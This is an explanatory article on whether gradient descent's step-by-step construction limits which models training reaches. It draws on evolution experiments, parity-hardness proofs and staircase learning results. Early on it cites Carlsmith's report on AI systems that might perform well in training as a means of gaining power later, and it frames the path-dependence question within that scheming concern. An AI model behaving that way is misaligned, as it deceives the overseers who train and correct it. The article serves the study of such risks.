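# Path dependence in machine learning: does building models step by step limit which models gradient descent can reach?

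## What does it mean to say that gradient descent builds a model step by step?

Path dependence in machine learning means that a trained model depends on the route training took to reach it. Almost every current AI system is a neural network, which engineers train rather than program line by line. They start with random numbers and run a procedure called gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The finished model is the result of a very long series of these changes.

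Like gradient descent, evolution works by small steps, which is plausibly why it has trouble producing some designs, such as wheels. Whether neural networks are similarly restricted is an open question. Some arguments about what kind of AI system training will produce compare the finished candidates and ask, for instance, which is simplest. Others consider what the model learns first and what that makes easy to learn next. Arguments of the second kind matter only if the path training takes affects the final model. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training as a means of gaining power later, separates this question from two others that usually go by the same name.

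### Weights, loss and the update rule

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes them from the architecture, which fixes how many units the network has, how they connect and which nonlinear function each applies. An architecture therefore defines a family of possible models, called its design space, and each setting of the weights specifies one of them.

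The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on the training data, for example the average squared gap between its outputs and the correct ones. Since the data stay fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, and one can picture it as terrain: every setting of the weights is a location, and the loss is the height there. Gradient descent moves downhill on this loss landscape by repeating one rule:

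w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights and L(w) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if only that weight increased. Subtracting the gradient moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales the step. Suppose there is a single weight, the loss is 2w², and η is 0.1. The slope is 4w, so from w = 1 the first step leads to 0.6 and the next to 0.36, while the loss falls from 2 to 0.72 to about 0.26. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, applies the same rule but estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at a time, because using all the data at every step would take too much computation.

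The rule starts from initial weights, each of which engineers usually draw at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The "seed" of a training run is the number that fixes these draws and other random choices, such as the order of the batches. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that anyone running this process can record every weight and every slope at every step. The difficulty is that so many parts interact. Stein and Raidl describe this interaction as feedback. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of all the others, and changing that weight alters the slopes for the rest.

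A network with two weights shows why this matters. Let its output be w₁ × w₂ × x, let the correct answer be 6x, and let the loss be ½(w₁w₂ − 6)². The slope for w₁ is then (w₁w₂ − 6) × w₂. If w₁ starts at zero and w₂ at 1, this slope has size 6 and w₁ moves quickly. If w₂ starts at 0.01 instead, the slope has size 0.06. If both weights start at zero, neither ever moves, although the network could compute 6x with other weights. A random start solves the problem in this tiny case, since it practically never lands on exactly zero. But a part that is useful only in combination with another part still gets little push until the other part is in place. This pattern is the basis of most claims about incrementalism, the requirement that a model's properties come about through small changes, each favoured by the gradient at that moment.

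A gradient descent step is sure to lower the loss only if it is small enough for the local curvature. In the one-weight example, if the loss is 12.5w² instead of 2w² and η stays at 0.1, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum and lands further up the other side. The loss rises in this way when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, study networks that hover around this threshold during training, with the loss rising over short stretches and falling over long ones. They derive a smoothed version of the training path along which the loss falls steadily. Their analysis covers training on the full data at every step. With small batches, the loss can also rise because a step that helps on one batch may hurt on the rest. An argument that requires every step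 to lower the loss therefore doesn't hold for gradient descent in general, but one that requires only improvement over longer stretches still can.

The weights are also distinct from the function they compute. In the two-weight network, the settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) are at different places on the landscape, but both compute 6x. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to its function, and many settings can share one function. The paper's experiments count two networks as the same function if they give the same labels to every item in a small test set, typically of 100 images. Two runs that end at different weights therefore may or may not have produced models that differ in a way a user would notice.

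### What a network can represent and what training reaches

An architecture can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes it, but gradient descent may never reach such a setting. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) describe the reachable functions as a subset of the realisable ones. Architecture and size limit which functions are realisable, and the optimiser, the data and the rest of the training procedure limit which of those are reachable. Their example is the recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. Theorists showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation a computer can. But the slopes that gradient descent uses often shrink to almost nothing in these networks, and Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues suggest that some functions may lie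 beyond regions where it has no signal to follow. They do not show that any particular function is unreachable.

The gap between what networks can represent and what gradient descent can learn is firmer for parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), networks of modest size can represent every parity function, but full-batch gradient descent cannot learn the class in any reasonable number of steps. Mathematicians who prove that a network with some property exists now tend to warn that gradient descent may not find it, as *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) does about its own theorem.

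"Reachable" is a useful term only under two conditions. Training must start from an ordinary point, since any model is reachable if training begins right next to it. The number of steps must also be feasible, since blind guessing would eventually find every representable model. Even then, reachability is a matter of degree. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) measure it by training one network, the student, on correct answers generated by another, the teacher. The student has at least as many units as the teacher, so a perfect solution exists. They define learnability as the probability that a student with random initial weights ends at zero loss, and estimate it by training many students and counting those whose loss drops below 10⁻¹⁸.

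### Three questions under one name

Suppose that a training run has produced a certain model. Carlsmith asks three things about it:

1. Would the same training process, run again from a different random start, have given an importantly different model?
2. Would a slightly different training process, say with another learning rate, have given an importantly different model?
3. Does the result depend on the fact that SGD has to build the model in a certain order, when it might have produced something else had it been able to skip straight to an end state?

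People use "path dependence" for all three. Plainer names are seed sensitivity, setup sensitivity and the effect of incrementalism, in that order.

Seed and setup sensitivity are easy to test, at least for small models, by running training again and comparing the results. Incrementalism is harder to test because gradient descent never skips to an end state, and one has to say which end state it would skip to. Carlsmith answers with a random sampler, an idea he takes from Mingard and colleagues. The sampler draws a complete set of weights from the distribution that engineers use for initialisation, and draws again until the resulting network does as well on the training data as the trained model did. Because it draws all the weights at once and never improves them, no part of the model has to be built before another.

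Mingard and colleagues state the comparison exactly. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights happen to compute the function f, and let S be the training data. The sampler returns f with probability

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits the data, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit. For SGD they define P_SGD(f|S), the probability that training from a random start arrives at f. If the two agree for every f, the order of construction makes no difference to the odds of getting any particular model, and training behaves as if it could jump. If they disagree, the order matters, and the size of the disagreement is a measure of how much. A related claim, the volume hypothesis, holds that apart from the loss itself, the main thing deciding which networks gradient descent produces is how much of weight space each kind fills. *Estimating the Probability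 of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) sets out both an unrealistically strong version and milder ones.

"Skipping to an end state" could also mean ranking all the finished models by loss, simplicity and whatever else training rewards, then picking the best. Carlsmith uses this picture too, when he considers whether SGD might "find a way" to the kind of model it favours. The advantage of the sampler is that it predicts probabilities, which we can compare with the frequencies from real training runs.

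The answer to the third question can be yes even when the answers to the first two are no. Carlsmith notes that every run, under every similar setup, might give the same model, while a process free to skip the intermediate stages might give a different one. If evolution were rerun a thousand times and never produced a wheel, that result would be perfectly repeatable, but evolution would still be severely restricted in what it could build.

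### Hubinger and Hebbar's broader definition

The term came into this debate with a wider meaning. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of how its training went. Under that heading they listed eight properties, lettered A to H:

- A: how much the final models differ between runs with different seeds
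- B: how much they differ after small changes to the training setup
- C: whether the differences fall into a few distinct clusters or spread over a continuum
- D: whether a model that has entered one cluster early stays there
- E: how well the half-trained model predicts the finished one
- F: how strongly early interventions, such as a few special training examples, affect the result
- G: whether circuits, the parts of a network that carry out identifiable pieces of its computation, survive from early training to the end
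- H: whether some formula applied to finished models, such as a count of their components, predicts which one training will choose, with no need to reason through the stages

They call a world high-path-dependence if early circuits persist, runs diverge and no formula of the kind in H exists. This mattered to them in practice because, if early structure persists, inspecting a model halfway through training gives some information about its finished form, and an early correction may last.

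Carlsmith objects to grouping the properties under one label because Hubinger and Hebbar "hypothesize without proof that they are correlated", and he does not want to assume that they are. His objection seems right, and Hubinger and Hebbar partly concede it by allowing that the properties could vary separately. Under a single label, an experiment on seeds counts as evidence for "high path dependence", and a reader then takes it to support a claim about the order of construction, on which it may have no bearing. Properties A and B match Carlsmith's first two questions. None of the eight quite matches his third, though H comes closest, because if the sampler describes training correctly, P_B is itself a formula of the kind that H requires.

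### Two basins

In a toy example of this separation, a model has one weight, which starts at a uniformly random point on an interval of length 4. The loss landscape has two valleys with flat floors. A model on either floor fits the training data perfectly, but the two floors correspond to functions that differ on inputs outside the training data. Gradient descent reaches the floor of valley A from any starting point in a stretch of length 3, though that floor is only 0.1 wide. From the remaining stretch of length 1, it reaches the floor of valley B, which is 0.3 wide.

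| | Starting points it catches | Width of floor | Gradient descent ends here | Random sampler ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basin A | 3 of 4 units | 0.1 | 75% | 25% |
| Basin B | 1 of 4 units | 0.3 | 25% | 75% |

Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so its chance of reaching A depends only on A's catchment, which contains three quarters of the starts. The sampler doesn't use the slopes. It draws points until one lands on a floor, which takes ten draws on average. A has only 0.1 of the 0.4 units of floor, so the sampler ends there a quarter of the time. Gradient descent therefore usually reaches A and the sampler usually doesn't, even though the landscape and the starting distribution are the same.

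The literature uses "basin" for both widths, which causes some confusion. Mingard and colleagues use "basin of attraction" for the catchment and "basin volume" for the amount of weight space that already computes the function. It is clearer to keep "basin" for the catchment, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* does, and call the flat part a low-loss region or floor.

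In the table, seeds matter and so does incrementalism. Changing the widths pulls them apart. Let A catch 3.999 units and B only 0.001, and shrink the floors to 0.0001 and 0.0003. Gradient descent now ends in A in all but one run in 4,000. Reruns agree, and a modest change to the learning rate or the starting interval will hardly alter that, so the answers to the first two questions are no. The sampler still prefers B by three to one, so the answer to the third is yes. (Anyone who deliberately placed the weight inside B's sliver at the start would get B every time, so property F on Hubinger and Hebbar's list can be present where A is absent.)

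With the original floors, if A catches 1 unit and B catches 3, gradient descent ends in A 25% of the time, as the sampler does. Two runs picked at random end in different places 37.5% of the time, so the outcome is very sensitive to the seed, but the order of construction has no effect on the odds.

The example shows that the three questions are logically distinct, but its landscape has one dimension and made-up widths, so it doesn't show where real networks fall. Mingard and colleagues give a reason to think that the mismatch in the table is atypical. The floors in the example differ in width by only a factor of three, so uneven slopes can easily give the valley with the narrower floor the larger catchment. They argue that in real networks the volumes belonging to different functions differ by many orders of magnitude, so a function with an enormously larger floor will probably have the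 larger catchment too. They call this a heuristic, and it is weaker for two functions whose volumes are close. Dimension also matters, because a ridge between two valleys is impassable on a line, but with millions of weights there may be a way around it.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct test is to fill in the last two columns of the table for a real network. This means training the network many times, recording how often it learns each function, and comparing those frequencies with the sampler's. Mingard and colleagues ran this kind of test, and Carlsmith regards their results as weak evidence against the importance of incrementalism.

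Whether repeated training runs agree tells us little about whether building a model in stages affects the result. Hubinger had cited a study in which copies of the language model BERT, trained on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently. Carlsmith replies, correctly, that this is compatible with the sampler picture, since a random sampler also returns different models on different draws. In grokking, a network performs at about chance on new inputs for a long time and then converges reliably on one algorithm, which Hubinger took as a sign of low path dependence. But the algorithm on which every run converges may be the one that is easiest to build in stages, as in the landscape where nearly every run ends at A.

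Effects of training order bear more directly on the third question. The sampler selects finished networks only by whether they fit the data, so the order of the examples cannot affect its results. If two orders of the same material, taken to the same final performance, lead to systematically different models, then at least one of them must produce models with different probabilities than the sampler does. Final performance must match because a model that has partly forgotten its early training fits different data, and the sampler would treat it differently too. The answer may also depend on what one measures. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) examines whether training history affects a network's internal representations even where the solutions are functionally similar. Such an effect would be evidence against the sampler as a description of the weights,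 but not as a description of behaviour.

In a teacher-student experiment, a perfect solution exists by construction. The sampler rejects every model that doesn't fit perfectly, so each student that gets stuck above zero loss is a case where building in steps changed the outcome. These cases show that training can miss a good fit. The case in the table matters more for predicting what kind of model training will produce. There, both candidates fit and training has to end in one of them, so counting failures doesn't help without an estimate of the sampler's odds.

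Those odds are hard to measure. The toy sampler needed ten draws, but for a network of any substantial size, so few random weight settings fit the data that finding one by sampling would take impossibly long. Mingard and colleagues mostly estimated the sampler's odds with a mathematical approximation that becomes exact only for infinitely wide networks. Carlsmith did not try to settle whether the path matters, but he guesses that it does. He expects incrementalism to have an effect by default, simply because SGD is incremental.

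## How does building in small steps limit what evolution can make?

Carlsmith points out that evolution, unlike the random sampler, cannot put an organism together from the top down. A new design usually takes several mutations, which are random copying errors in genes. The organisms that carry the first few mutations must survive and reproduce so that later mutations can build on them. If the early mutations are harmful, natural selection tends to remove them, and a better design that needs them may never arise.

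### Peaks and valleys

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured this problem as an adaptive landscape. Each location is a combination of genes, neighbouring locations differ by one mutation, and height is fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism with those genes can expect to leave. Selection moves a population uphill, so good designs are peaks, whereas on a loss landscape they are low points. A fitness valley is a stretch of less fit combinations between two peaks. Wright expected a very hilly surface because, according to *Wright's Adaptive Landscape* (2012), he thought genes that help in one combination are likely to harm in another.

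Suppose an organism has fitness 1, mutation A or mutation B alone lowers it to 0.9, and both together raise it to 1.2. Carriers of A leave 10% fewer offspring in each generation, so after 50 generations their share of the population is about half a percent of what it was. For the two mutations to combine, B has to appear in one of these carriers before they die out. This may well happen in a large population, but a combination that takes five harmful steps in a row will almost never arise.

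The usual anatomical example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls the voice box. It runs from the brain down into the chest, passes under a large artery near the heart and comes back up to the throat. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short route past the gills. As their land-living descendants evolved longer necks and the heart moved down, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each small increase in length did little harm, but moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required rearranging the embryo. Probably no series of harmless changes could have done that.

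Wheels are a weaker example than the nerve, for which the better design is obvious. Carlsmith mentions wheels, but adds that they might put animals at a disadvantage in many natural environments. They work well on hard, flat ground, which was rare before people built roads. If wheels serve animals badly, even a designer who could skip every intermediate stage wouldn't use them, so their absence isn't evidence that small steps limit evolution. Evolution has also produced microscopic rotating parts. Many bacteria swim by turning a filament with a rotary motor, and *Evolution: Like Any Other Science It Is Predictable* (Conway Morris, 2010) counts this motor among the devices that bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, evolved independently.

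### Experiments on the order of steps

Biologists can build the intermediate steps of an evolutionary path in the laboratory and check which of them work. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, did this for a bacterial enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations together raise resistance to one such drug, cefotaxime, by a factor of about 100,000. Each mutation can be present or absent, so the team made all 32 combinations and measured how much cefotaxime it took to stop bacteria with each one from growing. The five mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but selection can follow an order only if every step increases resistance, and 102 of the orders include at least one step that does not.

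One of the mutations, M182T, shows why. It makes the enzyme more stable but slightly worse at breaking down the drug, so on its own it does not increase resistance. Another, G238S, makes the enzyme much better at breaking down the drug but less stable. In bacteria that already have G238S, adding M182T raises the drug concentration they can withstand from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre. M182T can therefore spread once G238S is present, but not as the first of the five mutations.

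The 18 open orders are also far from equally likely. In Weinreich and colleagues' model, half of all evolutionary runs would take one of four orders if every helpful mutation had the same chance of spreading, and one of two if stronger mutations had better chances. All 18 orders lead to the best of the 32 combinations. Each of the other 31 has at least one mutation that improves it, so there is a single peak and a population cannot get stuck below it. A process that could skip straight to the best combination would end there too, so in this case the need for small steps restricts only the route.

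In a much longer experiment, the result did vary. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Researchers have grown them ever since in flasks with a little glucose, freezing samples every 500 generations. The liquid also contains citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved a weak ability to do so, and it grew several-fold once that ability improved. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that none of the other eleven had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

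The decisive mutation may have been extremely rare, or it may have been possible or useful only in cells that already had certain earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by thawing samples frozen at different times and letting them evolve again. If only rarity mattered, samples of any age should have been equally likely to produce citrate users. None appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced them significantly more often, so something in the population's history had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

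Biologists disagree about what that was. According to later work described in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, the population had first adapted to feeding on acetate, which other cells release. This changed its metabolism so that access to citrate, which had been harmful, became slightly useful. On that account, the ancestor faced a fitness valley, which adapting to a different food removed. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that weak citrate use can arise at any time, but that fitter competitors tend to drive it out before a second mutation can strengthen it. On either account, a process that could jump straight to fully developed citrate use would probably have done so in all twelve flasks, since most of the potential food was unused.

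*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) provides the cleanest test of whether intermediates must be useful. It used Avida, software in which short computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. In the standard setting, a program earned extra time for performing any of nine logical operations on strings of bits. The hardest, EQU, checks at each position whether two strings agree. The programs' only logical instruction is NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five NANDs in a coordinated sequence. The reward doubled with each NAND an operation required, so the simplest operations multiplied a program's processing time by 2 and EQU multiplied it by 32.

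| Operations that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the bottom row tried more distinct programs than those in the top row, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million, so they did not lack opportunities. Rewarding several simpler operations was enough for EQU to evolve. No particular one was essential, since EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two the researchers left unrewarded.

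Some steps lowered fitness, however. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced completely, 111 steps led from the ancestor to the first program that performed EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU removed the program's ability to perform NAND as a separate operation and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had that version. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the program that performed EQU, it could no longer do so.

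### Ways round a valley

Wright thought that populations cross valleys when they are divided into small groups, where chance can outweigh selection for a while. His rival R. A. Fisher put more weight on large populations and changing conditions. *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem* (2011) attributes to Fisher the view that fluctuating selection is the main cause of shifts in interacting gene combinations. A change in the environment may turn a valley into a slope.

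Mutations that neither help nor harm can also open a way past blocked routes, because they can spread through a population by chance. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reanalysed the cefotaxime data. If mutations can revert along the way, there are about 18 billion routes from the original enzyme to the resistant one, and resistance rises at every step on only 27 of them. Allowing neutral steps increases that number to 629, and allowing pairs of mutations to occur at once, but no neutral steps, increases it to 4,800. The chance that two runs take exactly the same route changes much less. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* finds that a protein with four variable positions can get round blocked direct routes by gaining a mutation and later losing it.

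Sexual reproduction can bring together mutations that arose in different individuals, but it can also separate them again. Lenski and colleagues note that their programs reproduced asexually, which let individually harmful mutations stay together long enough to produce a benefit.

The most general objection to Wright's picture is that real landscapes have far more than two dimensions. Wright knew this, and estimated that an accurate version would need about 9,000 dimensions. The theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets has argued since the 1990s that this difference is crucial. Suppose that every genotype has 1,000 neighbours one mutation away, and that each genotype is viable with the same small probability, independently of the others. Once that probability exceeds about 1 in 1,000, a viable genotype has on average more than one viable neighbour, and a large share of the viable genotypes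 form a single network that spans the whole space. A population can then move very far through the space without crossing a valley.

Whether a real genotype is viable is related to whether its neighbours are, but the more serious limitation is that such a network may not offer a findable route to a particular complex design. The Avida programs had many harmless mutations available, yet none of the 50 populations that evolved without rewards along the way found EQU. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* looks for routes between two relatives of the enzyme in the cefotaxime experiment that differ at 163 positions. Making the changes in random order led through sequences that a protein language model rated as implausible, while a guided search found routes without that drop in plausibility. The search was heading for a known destination, which evolution doesn't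 have, so evolution might not find these routes.

Conway Morris argues that evolution is predictable, based on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar designs. Convergence could mean that the route matters little, but Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, points out that it can also be a sign of constraint, if the lineages keep producing a few outcomes out of a wider range that would have worked. Carlsmith makes the same kind of argument in his reply to Hubinger about grokking. Convergence is also often partial. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a kind of lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger, because no primate had a beak to modify.

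### How gradient descent differs

Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change to all the weights at once will help most. In a space of n dimensions, a random step typically covers only about 1/√n of its length along the steepest direction, and is as likely to go the wrong way as the right one. With a billion weights, a small gradient step therefore improves the model roughly 30,000 times as much as a random step of the same length that happens to go the right way. This lets gradient descent follow slopes that are far too faint for mutation and selection to follow.

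Gradient descent, however, cannot move when the gradient is zero. This happens in the two-weight network when both weights are zero, although changing both together would help. A mutation that changed both could improve the network immediately. In 4 of the 23 Avida populations that evolved EQU, the final step was a double mutation. Random mutation can therefore be better than gradient descent at crossing a narrow valley.

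Evolution also works on a population, so a few individuals can carry an unpromising variant while the rest go on without it. The Avida program that lost more than half its fitness just before EQU evolved was one such variant. A training run has only one model, so it is more constrained unless engineers train several and keep the best. However, a single model has no competitors. If Leon and colleagues are right, early citrate users failed because other bacteria were improving faster, and nothing eliminates a half-trained network in that way. Something similar can happen inside the network, though, when one part reduces the error first and leaves little gradient for a better part to develop.

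Of the constraints on evolution, the need for viable intermediates limits gradient descent the least. An organism that dies young leaves no descendants, however promising its design. A network starts with random weights and useless outputs, but training continues anyway. Training can pass through any number of terrible models as long as the loss keeps falling, and it can tolerate short rises. It is still very unlikely to get through a long rise in the loss to reach a better model.

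Evolution and training differ less in their number of dimensions than one might expect. Hubinger reports a common view that training has so many dimensions to move in that it can generally find a path to whatever it favours. Carlsmith notes that evolution presumably works in a high-dimensional space too. The human genome has about three billion letters, as many as a small language model has weights, yet the human laryngeal nerve still takes its detour. A more important difference may be that weights vary continuously. A mutation replaces one letter with another in a single jump, whereas training can phase one mechanism out while it phases another in.

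Gradient descent also acts more directly than evolution on what it is improving. Genes affect the path of a nerve by guiding the growth of an embryo, so a mutation that rerouted the nerve would probably disturb much else. Carlsmith makes a related point about minds, that evolution selects genomes that build brains that then learn values, rather than selecting the values themselves. Training adjusts the weights used in the computation, which removes one source of valleys. But a single weight usually contributes to many computations, so a change that improves one can still damage others.

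The Avida result applies almost unchanged to gradient descent. If the loss falls only when a whole mechanism is complete, there is almost no slope towards its parts, and calculating the slope exactly doesn't help. If the parts reduce the loss by themselves, training can build on them. Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability and later work on "staircase" functions make this idea mathematically precise. Language models train on text that contains problems of every difficulty, so their situation is probably closer to the top row of the table than the bottom.

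## Which functions can gradient descent provably not build?

Parts of a network that are useful only in combination can delay each other during training. In simple networks, mathematicians can calculate how long this delay lasts. For some functions it is so long that training never finishes in practice, although the network could represent them.

### Why learning comes in stages

Take the two-weight network again, now with output a × b × x and correct answer s × x, and write u for the product ab. If the weights start out equal and the steps are very small, u follows the equation

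du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. While u is small it grows exponentially, and it levels off as it approaches s. It reaches half its target at

t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀),

where u₀ is its starting value. With u₀ = 0.001, this takes about 1.9 units of time for s = 2 and 6.2 for s = 0.5. When the stronger product is half finished, the weaker one has reached only about 1% of its target.

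Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, extended this calculation to deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Such a network learns links between input patterns and output patterns. In data on living things, for example, a strong link might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. With standardised inputs and suitable starting weights, the network learns each link independently, following the equation above with s as the link's strength, so learning a link takes time roughly proportional to 1/s. If the strengths differ enough, the loss stays nearly flat, drops as the network learns the strongest link, and flattens again until the next one. Simulations from small random weights came close to the formula, as did a network with nonlinear units, although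 Saxe and colleagues expect the nonlinear network's match to depend on the task.

These stages affect the order of learning but not the final result. In the loss landscape of these networks, every local minimum is also a global one, so with enough time gradient descent finds the best fit that the network's size allows. Likewise, the antibiotic-resistance enzyme had few open routes, but all of them led to the same peak. If training stops early, the weaker links will be missing, but longer training would add them. The links are also independent of one another, so deep linear networks cannot show what happens when one part of a mechanism is useless without the rest.

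### Parity

Gradient descent provably cannot build some parity functions. A parity function tests whether the number of −1s among the relevant bits is odd or even. If each of the d input bits is written as +1 or −1, the function is the product of the relevant bits, for example x₁x₂x₃. The learner is given random inputs with their correct products and has to work out which bits are relevant.

A network that multiplies only two of the three bits in x₁x₂x₃ is no more accurate than a coin toss, because x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ agree only when x₃ is +1, which is half the time. Any two different parity functions are likewise uncorrelated, since their product averages zero over all inputs.

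As a result, the gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter. With a squared loss, the slope for a weight is the average over the inputs of (output − target) × g, where g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The target affects this slope only through its correlation with g, which is the average of g × target. There are 2ᵈ parity functions on d bits, and they are all uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of their correlations with g add up to at most the average of g². For a target parity function picked at random, the expected squared correlation is therefore at most that average divided by 2ᵈ.

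Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove such a bound for any architecture and several common losses. If G² is the average of g², summed over all the weights, then the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most G²/2ᵈ. With 30 bits, changing the target typically changes the gradient by at most about 1/33,000 of G. With 50 bits, the change relative to G is smaller than the relative rounding error of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks wide enough to represent every parity function. At around 30 bits, accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train.

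### Learning from averages

The same difficulty affects many methods besides gradient descent. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys a model of learning that Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, in which the learner has no access to individual examples. It can only make statistical queries, which are requests for an average over all the data, such as how often the label is +1 when x₁ is +1. Each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on the full data fits this model because a gradient is a list of averages, which noise or rounding makes inexact.

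A learner facing an unknown parity function will get the uninformative answer "zero" to almost every query. Parity functions are all uncorrelated with each other, so a single query can have a correlation of τ or more with at most about 1/τ² of them, and an answer of zero rules out only those. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ candidates. If τ is 0.001, each zero rules out at most about a million of them, so the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries. A network with a billion weights gets a billion answers from each gradient, but it would still need about 10¹⁵ steps.

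Other methods can learn parity easily. Each example gives one equation about which bits belong to the product, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, needs only slightly more than 100 examples to solve for 100 bits. It works because it combines individual examples exactly, using information that averaging destroys. If a small share of the labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails too, and nobody knows an efficient replacement. The imagined random sampler would also succeed, given unlimited draws and enough data to rule out every other function. So in this case, the need to follow a gradient clearly limits what training can build. But when training fails on parity, it produces a model that only guesses, rather than a different model that works equally well.

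### Staircases and leaps

A harder question is what separates functions like parity from the many complicated functions that networks do learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, give an answer for functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. Compare two targets that use the same three of d bits:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Networks of similar size can represent both x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The second is a staircase function, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new bit. Its first term correlates with a single bit, so the gradient moves the weights towards x₁ from the start. Once the network responds to x₁, it needs only one new bit to learn x₁x₂, and then one more to learn x₁x₂x₃. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the weights have to align with all three bits at once, and the gradient in that direction is much smaller.

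Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by the leap. Go through the terms one at a time and count how many new variables each term adds. The leap is the largest of these counts, for whichever order of the terms makes it smallest. Their conjecture is that SGD with a fresh example at each step needs about

d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The total computation for a network of fixed size is about d^max(leap, 2), because every step involves d inputs.

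| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps if d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |

The last column shows only how the amount of training needed scales, but the differences are large. Adding x₁x₂x₃ to the six-bit product reduces the training needed to learn it by a factor of about a million. The digital organisms in Avida likewise evolved the hardest operation only when simpler ones also earned a reward. But the extra term has to involve the right variables. If we add x₇ instead, the leap is still six.

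The general formula is a conjecture, and it allows for rare exceptions where the terms have special coefficients. Abbe and colleagues prove a version for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, on inputs drawn from a bell curve and a limited family of targets. They also trained both layers together, with ordinary SGD, on a target whose four terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 bits. The error dropped four times, with long plateaus between drops, roughly as the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the number of relevant variables stays small as d grows. With many relevant variables, a network might find all of them through easy terms and still have difficulty computing a large product of them.

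The table also shows that a simpler function isn't always easier to build. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a shorter formula than the staircase that contains it, but it takes longer to learn. This isn't yet evidence that training prefers complicated models to simple ones, because the two functions give different outputs and so are not alternative fits to the same data.

### Evolution faces the same limit

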